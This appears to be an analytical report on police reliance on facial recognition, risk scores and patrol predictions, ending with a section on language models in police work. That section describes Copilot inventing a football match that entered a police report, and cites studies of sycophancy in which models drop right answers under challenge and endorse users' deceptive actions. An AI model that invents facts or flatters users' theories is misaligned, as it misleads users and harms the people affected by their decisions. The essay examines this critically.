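The detective usually also sees a similarity score, which is easy to misread. Jacksonville officers had a "93% match" for Robert Dillon, whom police accused of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. Dillon is suing, and his lawyers explain in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that such a score isn't the probability that two pictures show the same person. In the example, all 46 innocent people could have scored 93%.

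These errors probably affect some groups more than others. The Post counted eight wrongful arrests in January 2025, and seven of the people arrested were black. In US government tests in 2019, some software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify black and Asian people as it was to misidentify white men. Newer software may do better, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* concludes that better accuracy has not removed the differences.

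### Why a witness adds so little

After a search, detectives often put the candidate's picture in a line-up with several others and show it to a witness. If the witness picks the candidate, this does not independently confirm the match, because the software selected that person for looking like the culprit and the witness is choosing on the same basis.

The way police build line-ups makes this worse. They choose the other pictures, called fillers, to resemble the suspect. The ACLU's lawyers point out that an innocent candidate resembles the culprit, while the fillers only resemble the candidate. So the candidate will usually look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, told the Post, "Of course they're going to pick him."

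The value of a witness's choice depends on how much more often witnesses pick culprits than innocent suspects:

**odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × (share of culprits picked ÷ share of innocent suspects picked)**

In the 100 searches, the odds that the suspect is the culprit are 54 to 46 before the line-up. Suppose witnesses pick 36 of the 54 culprits (two-thirds) and 23 of the 46 lookalikes (half). Dividing two-thirds by one-half gives 1.33, so a witness's pick raises the odds by only a third.

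If the police had instead found the same numbers of guilty and innocent suspects through, for example, stolen goods, the innocent ones would have no special resemblance to the culprit, and witnesses might pick only five of them. An identification by the same witnesses would then be much stronger evidence. The table also shows a check that doesn't involve faces. The assumption is that records of people's whereabouts clear 40 of the innocent candidates and, by mistake, four of the culprits.

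| Check | Culprits still suspected | Innocent people still suspected | Share who are culprits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 46 | 54% |
| Witness picks a suspect found by facial recognition | 36 | 23 | 61% |
| Witness picks a suspect found another way | 36 | 5 | 88% |
| Records of where a facial recognition candidate was | 50 | 6 | 89% |

The rates are invented, and real ones depend on how well the witness saw the culprit. But a line-up after a facial recognition search is nearly always weaker evidence than an ordinary one.

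Jacksonville detectives were looking for a man who had sold a stolen car in a supermarket car park, and facial recognition software gave Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. The buyer picked him from a line-up. But time cards showed that Richardson had been at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home and job*. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

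The ACLU's lawyers say witnesses wrongly picked the software's candidate in more than half of the 15 known cases. These cases can't show how often witnesses choose lookalikes in general, because when a witness rejects the candidate, the police may drop the lead, and the case is then never counted.

An officer or examiner who compares the two faces has the same difficulty as the witness. A trained Michigan examiner wrongly picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates as a watch thief, and later described in detail how his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched the thief's. The Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science* concludes that the software's mistakes and the reviewer's can compound each other.

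Officers don't always act on independent evidence when they have it. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after a facial recognition search even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Dillon alleges that the officer in his case knew that a search of licence-plate records had not found his vehicles in the county around the day of the crime, but left this out of the warrant application.

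### What the records of 23 police departments show

The Post asked police departments for their records to find out whether the wrongful arrests were the work of only a few careless officers. Reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 were too vague to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the result. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules.

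In some of these cases, officers had only compared the faces by eye or shown a witness a photograph, and the reporters didn't count either as independent evidence. Police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one report.

The figure of 15 out of 23, or 65%, is a share of departments, not of arrests. One arrest without independent evidence was enough to put a department among the 15, even if its officers had properly investigated a hundred others. The true share is also uncertain because 17 more departments had vague records. If none of them had made such an arrest, the share would be 15 out of 40, or 38%. If all of them had, it would be 32 out of 40, or 80%. Departments that refused to share records may be better or worse than those that agreed.

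An arrest made without independent evidence can still be of the right person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four of these arrests. One suspect pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the Post published its findings. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense in identifying people.

Even so, the review is good evidence that the problem goes well beyond a few officers, since 15 departments in 12 states had made the same kind of arrest. It also shows that police often don't get corroboration even when a rule requires it.

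### Live alerts in London

When live facial recognition in Britain matches a passer-by to a watchlist, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. This seems safer than a database search followed by a warrant, because the officer can look at the person and ask for identification straight away.

In the first independent review of the Metropolitan Police's trials, published in July 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray described a "presumption to intervene". Officers tended to stop people whom the system had matched to the watchlist, even when the match was wrong, according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*. In a later paper, Fussey and two other sociologists argued that the alert primes officers to see someone as suspicious. With live facial recognition, an officer starts with the computer's suggestion instead of first noticing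 and recognising a wanted person themselves.

In a later case, the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, as he was going home from a volunteer shift. Officers held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. This looks like the strong form of automation bias, because the officers had seen evidence against the match.

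A half-hour street stop is much less serious than months in jail. It is also reasonable for officers to be somewhat willing to act on alerts, which would otherwise be useless. The risk is that they stop judging the match for themselves before they approach someone. Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that forces should monitor how often, and in what circumstances, officers decide against such tools. If forces also recorded which alerts were right, they could calculate *a* and *o*, the rates at which officers accept right and wrong advice.

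### "Just one tool in a large toolbox"

Police generally agree that a search result shouldn't be enough for an arrest. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office called facial recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and denied that it had been the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. Its sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably kick a detective out of his office for offering a match as probable cause. The sheriff's office that runs FACESNXT says the results are never "matches" and always require independent investigation.

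For a detective with no suspect, a name with a 54% chance of being right is a valuable lead, which is a strong argument for using the software to generate leads. Many tips from the public are surely less reliable, and few people would say police should ignore them. In the invented example, officers who investigated all 100 candidates properly could find most of the 54 culprits and quietly rule out most of the 46 innocent people. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, federal investigators used facial recognition alongside phone location data and social media posts. The investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

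Calling a search result a lead doesn't make clear what an officer should do next. Police in Jacksonville Beach, who arrested Dillon, already had a written policy calling results "strictly investigative leads". Dillon's lawyers say the policy gave no concrete guidance on what evidence officers needed before they arranged a line-up or applied for a warrant. Detroit and Indiana have more specific rules, which prohibit arrests based only on a search result and a photo line-up. In Richardson's case, the only investigative step besides the search that Reason could identify was a line-up, which detectives showed to the buyer and his brother.

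The criminologist Ian Adams told CNN that the mistakes are usually "a technology and people problem". That seems right, but the technology is still partly at fault, because a tool that always produces a name, often with an impressive percentage beside it, makes it easier for people to make mistakes.

### The searches nobody counts

Police have published some impressive totals for facial recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists. New York's police department made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in its first five years of using it, the Metropolitan Police reported 100 arrests using it with mounted cameras, and police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

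These figures show that facial recognition can help police find people. They don't show how often it is right, or how many of these people the police would have found anyway. The most important missing number is how many searches led to the arrest of the right person. To interpret it, we would also need to know how many searches police ran, how many produced a candidate, and how many innocent candidates officers arrested or ruled out before an arrest.

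There may be many more wrongful arrests than the 15 known nationwide, because defendants often don't know that police used facial recognition. If just 1% of New York's 2,878 arrests were mistaken, that would be about 29 people. *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (The Washington Post, 2024) used records of more than 1,000 investigations, provided by departments in 15 states, and found that police rarely disclosed the technology's role. In January 2025, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure.

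Accuracy in laboratory tests doesn't establish how accurate the software is in police work. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody had independently tested the software as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list.

A study of clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, could show whether facial recognition helps overall. It could compare police forces that adopted the software at different times, or randomly assign eligible cases within a force to an immediate or delayed search. Simply comparing cases with and without a search would be misleading, because police can run a search only when they have a picture of someone, and a picture also makes a case easier to solve in other ways.

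Clearance alone would be a poor measure of success. American police generally count a crime as cleared once they have arrested and charged someone and handed the case to the courts. By that standard, the cases against Gatlin and Lipps could both have counted as cleared. Researchers would need to follow each case to its outcome and check the evidence behind any guilty plea. They would also need to measure whether crime fell, since a force could make more arrests without preventing any crimes.

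## Risk scores and patrol predictions that officers may override

A risk score predicts something that hasn't happened yet, whereas a facial recognition match is already right or wrong when an officer receives it, even if nobody finds out until much later. If software gives a man a 30% chance of attacking his former partner within six months, an officer can't check that evening whether the number is right. Waiting six months doesn't settle it either, because if the 30% is correct, most men with that score will not attack their former partners.

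Researchers can therefore judge scores only over many cases. A score of 30% is well calibrated if about 30 of every 100 men who receive it go on to attack. But an officer dealing with one man must still decide whether a 30% risk justifies an alarm button or daily patrols. That depends on how bad it would be to provide too little protection or too much, which the score doesn't measure.

### Predictions that change the outcome

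What police do about a prediction can also change whether it comes true. Suppose 100 women each face a 40% risk of another attack, and the software scores them all correctly. Police protection halves the risk, so 20 women are attacked again instead of 40. Compared with these outcomes, the scores will look twice as high as they should have been. If the developers then lower the scores, police may withdraw protection that was working.

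Patrol predictions can have the opposite problem. If two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but police happened to record 12 offences in one last month and 10 in the other, the software may send an extra patrol to the first. If that patrol finds three minor offences that nobody would have reported, the recorded totals become 15 and 10. The prediction then seems correct, and the software sends more patrols. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, cite research on such loops, in which police keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

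Karanasios notes that the British government announced a crime-prediction prototype in August 2025 and plans to deploy it nationwide by 2030. The prototype combines crime mapping with analysis of people's behaviour, using data from police, councils and social services.

### Where Dutch officers expect a robber to flee

The most direct evidence on how serving officers treat predictions they disagree with is a Dutch study, *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). In it, 124 street-level officers each worked through up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The suspects had just fled, and the officer had to choose which of two locations to go to to intercept them. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

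The researchers had already asked other officers which location they would expect to be right. For example, cash machine robbers usually escape in fast cars on the motorway, so those officers expected the location by the motorway entrance to be right. The researchers then randomly varied which location the AI recommended and whether it gave a short reason. Participating officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, producing 294 ratings.

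| Average trust (out of 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matched police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation contradicted it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted matching recommendations more, by an estimated 0.38 points (95% range 0.13 to 0.62), or about a third of a standard deviation. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points (95% range -0.13 to 0.40), which could easily be chance, though a modest benefit is still possible.

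Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Average trust in the contradictory recommendations was still above the midpoint of the scale. Trust was also only weakly linked to action. Each extra point of trust went with 28% higher odds of following the AI, but in the researchers' model, the gap in trust between matching and contradictory recommendations would change the share of officers who followed them by only about two percentage points.

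The real difference may be much larger, because an officer who already favours the motorway will go there whatever the AI recommends. But the paper doesn't report how often officers followed each kind of recommendation. The researchers also left out a group of officers who chose a location without AI advice, because that group couldn't test the hypotheses. Their choices could have shown how many officers the AI persuaded to change their minds.

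Neither location was the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether officers were wise to be selective. If they know something about robbers that the software doesn't account for, they are right to trust it less when its predictions contradict their own. But if the software has detected a real change in how robbers escape, the same habit will lead officers to discount useful new information.

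### Selective adherence and stereotypes

Selective adherence is more worrying when the existing belief is a prejudice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this with Dutch participants in a task unrelated to policing. Participants acted as school board members and chose which of three teachers' contracts to end. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score predicting future performance, and were told the scores were 95% accurate. Some believed the scores came from an algorithm, and others believed they came from human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

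Most participants ignored the score. In the first experiment, with 605 people, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did when it came from consultants. These similar rates show no sign of automation bias, although people who use a reliable system every day might defer to it more.

The researchers then gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed her when her name was Dutch and 12.3% when it was Moroccan. The result is only just significant, and only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which counts differences in the expected direction alone. Most of the gap also came from people who thought the advice was human:

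| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |

The contrast between the two rows could be due to chance. Still, a one-point gap is very little evidence that people use algorithms in particular to justify a prejudice.

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, the pattern reversed. Participants of Dutch descent were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0%) than the one with the Dutch name (8.3%). A month earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor for benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have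 wanted to look unprejudiced because they answered through a government-owned survey panel.

Evidence from real courts is closer to police work. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study of Kentucky, which had made risk scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. Judges there were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Court records don't include everything a judge knew about a defendant, so prejudice may not explain the whole difference. But a single override rate for all the judges would not have shown the difference.

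### Explaining a patrol hotspot

Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether better explanations would help people tell good patrol predictions from bad ones. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose a hotspot to patrol, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw an explanation in words, pictures or both.

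No kind of explanation made people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The retired officers chose the correct hotspot in about four of the eight rounds and the public in about three. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right in four rounds, and someone who always followed the notes would have been right in five.

Explanations made the AI seem more helpful to the public, who rated pictures, with or without words, as more useful than no explanation. Retired officers who saw words and pictures together reported more trust than the others, but there were only 12 officers across four groups, so one or two individuals could account for the difference. Twelve members of the public said they went with the AI's answer when an explanation was too hard to follow. A force that adds explanations to help officers catch mistakes could therefore cause them to miss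 more.

The researchers had to decide which hotspot was correct in each round. They point out that nobody could prove this in real life without complete information about crime in every area. A force that wanted to score its own officers this way would have no known correct answers to compare their choices with.

### Sceptics who take the advice

Professionals also show the gap between stated trust and behaviour found in the flight simulator and face matching experiments. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 1,019 Americans who had worked in law enforcement or the law. About 29% had law enforcement experience, and most of the rest were lawyers or paralegals.

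In the experiment on risk, participants read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. The researchers randomly attributed the new estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the participant. They measured its influence as:

**weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|**

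A lawyer who starts at 40%, sees advice of 70% and moves to 55% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it.

Participants gave the algorithm's estimates about 0.06 more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 0.12 more than the survey's, even though the estimates were the same. But 79% of participants gave the advice a weight below 0.5, so they relied mostly on their own judgement.

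In one of the other two experiments, support for a warrant to search a suspect's home was about as high when facial recognition had identified the suspect as when an eyewitness had. It was about five percentage points lower when the identification came from an anonymous informant. In the other experiment, participants deciding how long a drug offender should spend in prison stayed closer to advice from a prosecutor or probation officer than to the same advice from a judge or an algorithm. They may accept forecasts from software but not judgements about punishment. Or a prosecutor may be especially persuasive when recommending a light sentence.

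Participants' written comments on the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing were more negative than positive. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed their estimates to match the algorithm's exactly. Another wrote "Algorithms are good" but had given the algorithm's advice no weight.

Kennedy and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice, not whether moving made their estimates more accurate. So the results show that professionals are willing to use algorithms, but not that they defer too much. Akue is now recruiting police and intelligence staff for an experiment on risk scores in a counter-terrorism case (*AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*). The experiment will have the same limitation, because the case is deliberately ambiguous and has no right answer.

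### How VioGén scores a woman's risk

Spain's VioGén is one of the world's largest police risk-scoring systems. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007 to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a current or former partner. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes the version that Spain introduced in 2019. When a woman makes a complaint, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators, such as threats, weapons and the man's jealousy, as present or absent. Each indicator present adds points, and those more strongly linked to further violence in past cases add more. The total places the woman at one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

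A higher VioGén risk level brings more protection. Officers occasionally make discreet checks on women at the lowest levels and give those at the highest an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Police reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours and a low-risk one every 60 days. In 2021, 87% of the 69,469 active cases were rated negligible or low risk, 12% were medium and fewer than 1% were high or extreme.

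A woman's risk level depends on the resources available to protect women as well as on the danger she faces. The developers chose the boundaries between levels so that the lowest level would miss few dangerous cases, but also so that the number of women at each level would suit those resources. In an earlier version, a total of up to 21.886 points meant low risk and anything above that meant medium.

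### Where the 95% comes from

Officers can raise VioGén's risk level but can't lower it. Eticas reports that officers leave the level unchanged in 95% of cases and argues that they are handing the decision to the system. The figure comes from a 2014 study, so it predates the current questionnaire. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, attributes a similar figure to Spanish officials. Either officers' practice has barely changed in a decade or the officials were repeating the old number.

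Even if the 95% figure is current, it is weak evidence that officers defer too much. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it unchanged, which counts as agreement. Officers also influence the score before they see it, because they fill in the questionnaire. An officer who believes a woman is in serious danger may already have marked the doubtful indicators as present, and so have no reason to override the score. And if the score is usually reasonable, officers should usually accept it.

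Research cited by Eticas found that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. This is a better warning sign because extra work gives officers less time to think but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

### Women killed after a low score

About 8% of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk have reported further harm, according to Interior Ministry figures in The Star. Since 2007, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

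Most women in the system have low scores, so many of those killed would have low scores even if the scores were informative. In the 2021 caseload, 87% of cases were at the bottom two levels. If the levels were unrelated to who was killed, about 85 of the 98 women should have been at those levels, but only 55 were. The other 43 came from the 13% of cases at medium risk or above, so a woman at those levels was roughly five times as likely to be killed as a woman below them. The comparison is rough because the killings happened over many years and the 98 may not be typical. Protection probably also saved some women with high scores, which would make the scores look less informative than they are.

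So VioGén seems to identify real differences in danger, but more than half of the women in the review came from the levels with the least protection. Officers would need to find those few women among tens of thousands with similar scores, and nobody has shown that they can. *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*, the official record of a British tool for the same purpose, states that officers can't accurately assess the risk of future domestic harm without help from a tool. This claim comes from people with a tool to justify, but a fair test of VioGén would compare it with officers' unaided judgement, not with perfect foresight.

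Outsiders have struggled to test VioGén. Published research on it has been fairly positive, the criminologist Medina Ariza said in The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022), but critics object that many of the researchers work on the tool with the government. Eticas offered to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas then carried out an external audit without the ministry's data, working with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors. In Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 80% of the women interviewed reported problems with VioGén, and only 35% knew their own score. Interviews can show that women didn't understand a question or felt rushed, but not how often the scores are wrong.

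The economist Jeffrey Grogger (2024), who studies domestic abuse cases in Greater Manchester, separates two questions about such tools: "Does it predict?" and "Does it protect?" VioGén could rank women's danger well and still fail to protect them if the measures attached to each risk level don't work. Researchers cited by Eticas say a control group is impossible for legal and ethical reasons, since it would mean withholding protection from women who need it. Evaluators could instead compare women just above and just below a boundary between levels. Women who score just below 21.886 points face almost the same danger as women just above, but receive less protection. If those just above suffered clearly less harm afterwards, the extra protection would be the likely reason.

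### Durham's opposite problem

Critics of VioGén mostly worry that its scores are too low. By contrast, Karanasios reports that Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool, an earlier British system, overestimated suspects' likelihood of reoffending and that there was discrimination in its datasets.

A force might choose to overestimate risk if it thinks that missing a violent offender is worse than wrongly labelling a harmless one. But while an overestimate from VioGén gives a woman protection she didn't need, one from a tool like Durham's may deny a suspect the chance of more lenient treatment. VioGén's rule that officers can only raise a score makes sense for protecting victims, but in Durham it would have prevented officers from correcting the tool's main error, which was overestimating risk.

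### Judging officers by how often they override

Override rates can mislead forces and their critics, who often treat a low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping and a high one as a sign of independent judgement. In the invented example below, officers in each of four forces receive 1,000 recommendations on whether someone needs protection, and somebody later establishes the right answers. Forces A and D use a tool that is right 93.5% of the time, while forces B and C use one that is right 70% of the time.

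| Force | Accepted advice | Rejected advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950, of which 930 right | 50, of which 5 right | 975 |
| B | 950, of which 665 right | 50, of which 35 right | 680 |
| C | 600, of which 540 right | 400, of which 160 right | 780 |
| D | 600, of which 561 right | 400, of which 374 right | 587 |

Forces A and B have the same 95% acceptance rate that Eticas reports for VioGén. Officers in force A reject few recommendations because few are wrong, and 45 of their 50 rejections are correct. Officers in force B accept 285 wrong recommendations. Officers in forces C and D override 40% of the advice. In force C, these overrides produce better results than the tool would alone, but in force D, officers reject 374 right answers and correct only 26 wrong ones.

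When there are only two possible answers, overriding advice increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of the rejected advice was wrong. A police force can't check this from its override rate. It needs to know how much of the accepted advice and how much of the rejected advice was right. Mehrotra and colleagues recorded how often participants agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer, but needed a separate measure, based on the correct hotspot, to tell whether agreeing or switching was a good idea.

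It is especially hard to tell whether rejected advice was accurate when it came from a real risk score. Suppose a Spanish officer raises a woman's risk level from low to medium and nobody attacks her. The officer may have been wrong about the danger, or the extra protection may have prevented an attack.

VioGén's one-way rule makes it easier to test officers' judgment when they think a score is too high. Because officers can't lower a score, a woman at medium risk keeps that level even if the officer would have chosen a lower one. The ministry could ask officers to record when they would have lowered a score, and then compare those women with others at the same level who received the same protection. If those women suffered much less harm than the others, the officers knew something that the 35 indicators didn't capture, but if they suffered just as much, the officers' doubts added nothing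 to the score.

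## When the operator is mistaken or dishonest

A Spanish officer who raises a woman's VioGén risk level is correcting the software, but with a language model the operator may be the one who needs correcting. The model will draft almost any document the operator asks for, so if the operator is wrong or lying, it produces a bad document faster and in better prose.

An operator and an AI can go wrong together in three ways. The AI may invent something that the operator believes and passes on. The operator may have a wrong theory, which the AI supports. Or the operator may ask for something improper, and the AI may comply. A careful operator can stop an invented fact by checking it, but may not notice that the AI is only echoing a theory, and a dishonest operator isn't looking for mistakes.

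### How a nonexistent match became police intelligence

West Midlands Police recommended keeping Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters away from the match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. The recommendation went to Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, a panel that advises on safety at large events. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, and MPs on the Home Affairs Committee later examined the intelligence behind it. Cooke gave the home secretary his preliminary views in January, in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), and the committee published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) in February.

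| Date | What the force did | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Spoke to Dutch police about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in November 2024 | Nobody recorded the meeting, and an officer later disposed of the handwritten notes |
| 7 October | Briefed the advisory group orally | One discrepancy, about burned flags |
| 10 October | Sent the group's chair a letter explaining its preference for a ban | False claims about Amsterdam, some of the material from an AI search |
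| 16 October | Briefed the group again, which advised a ban | The briefing didn't repeat the false claims |
| 24 October | Gave the group a written report | Repeated the false claims and added others, including a match against West Ham |
| 1 December and 6 January | Told MPs that the West Ham reference didn't come from AI | It came from Microsoft Copilot |

The West Ham match can't have caused the original decision, because it first appeared in a report written more than a week later. But the chair intended to use that report to reconsider the ban from scratch, and the ban stood. The chair had also received other material from an AI search in the letter of 10 October, before the group decided. So Copilot contributed to the written case for the ban, though nobody can say how much difference it made.

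Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, and a member of the force told his inspectors that one of them, the West Ham match, was "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, but didn't say which ones. At least one mistake seems to have been human. The report gave the number of police officers on the streets of Amsterdam as 5,000, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

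Most of the errors made the Maccabi fans look more dangerous. According to the report, they threw members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, and the committee agreed. The case therefore involves a wrong theory as well as an invented fact. Claims that suited the theory went into the report with little checking, whether they came from software or from someone's memory of a video call.

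The force could easily have checked the match against a list of past fixtures, which shows that West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening. But some of the material in the report bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the officer in charge of match intelligence had no part in preparing it. The advisory group didn't challenge the report effectively. The Sunday Times exposed other errors by asking the Dutch police, an independent source.

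The force then struggled to establish where the sentence had come from. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, told MPs in December that the match came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing on 12 January. The committee accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead it, but found that people inside the force already knew about Copilot before his second appearance. According to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the force had not authorised the use of AI at that stage. This may help to explain why nobody volunteered the information sooner.

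Guildford has since retired, and his temporary successor paused the use of Copilot across the force, as The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination* reports. The pause would prevent Copilot from producing another invented match, but people could still misremember figures.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC hadn't yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

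### A suspicion that comes back as corroboration

Anyone could have proved that Copilot's invented match was false, but a model might support an officer's mistaken theory without writing a false sentence.

One reason models do this is sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. The suggestion reduced one model's accuracy by up to 27%.

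In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers. The models gave way in 58.2% of all cases. In 43.5% of cases, they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, as a good assistant should. In 14.7%, they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Challenges that included a citation were the most damaging, which is a bad sign for police work, where a wrong belief often comes with an official-looking reference.

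Models can also be too approving of what people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who received the approving answers became more convinced that they were in the right. They also rated those answers as better, so a police force that chose its assistant by officers' preference might choose the most sycophantic one.

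Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and none of the tests used a police file, so the percentages are poor estimates for a current police assistant. But the way a leading question works doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

In a hypothetical case, a detective investigating a warehouse fire suspects the owner, who was in debt, and asks an AI assistant to summarise the evidence that the owner started it. The assistant accurately lists the debts, a recent increase in the insurance and a phone signal near the building. The file also mentions a sacked employee who had made threats and an electrician's warning about the wiring. Even an assistant with no tendency to flatter would leave these out, because the detective asked only for evidence against the owner.

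The detective then writes that AI analysis supports the owner's involvement. The assistant has added no evidence, since every fact it listed was already in the file and the detective's suspicion determined which facts it picked. But a supervisor may read the analysis as a second source that agrees with the detective.

The odds calculation that shows how little a line-up adds after a facial recognition search also applies here. Suppose that 40% of detectives' theories at this stage are right. Suppose also that the assistant supports 80% of the right theories and 30% of the wrong ones when asked a neutral question, but 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones when asked a leading question.

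| Question | Chance that the theory is right before asking | Chance after the assistant supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 64% |
| Leading | 40% | 44% |

When a detective asks an AI a leading question, an answer that supports the detective's theory is very weak evidence, but it may look as convincing as an answer to a neutral question. A detective who doesn't allow for the question's wording will be far too confident in the theory.

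Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect. If the assistant supports a wrong theory 30% of the time, and its answers vary independently, a detective who asks the neutral question five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one supportive answer. If only that answer goes in the file, someone reading the file can't know about the other four.

### The Derbyshire allegations

In June 2026 Derbyshire Police announced a criminal investigation into one of its officers on suspicion of perverting the course of justice. The officer allegedly used AI to "create evidential material in a number of cases", according to the force's statement in NDTV's *British Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Fabricate Evidence*.

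Unnamed sources allege that the officer, a detective, used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, with prompts meant to secure the outcomes the detective wanted. Irish Legal News' *England* reports that some rape convictions are under review.

These remain allegations. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported in mid-June that police had made no arrests, and Thorne later noted that nobody had brought charges. The most recent account, Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026), reported on 22 October that the investigation was still open and that the Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams and courts that the alleged conduct might have affected.

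If the allegation is true, the harm may extend to victims as well as defendants. A judge can take a victim's statement into account when passing sentence, so an exaggerated one could lead to a longer sentence than the offender deserved. A woman who was raped, and whose own words would have been enough, could also see the conviction challenged because a detective had embellished her statement.

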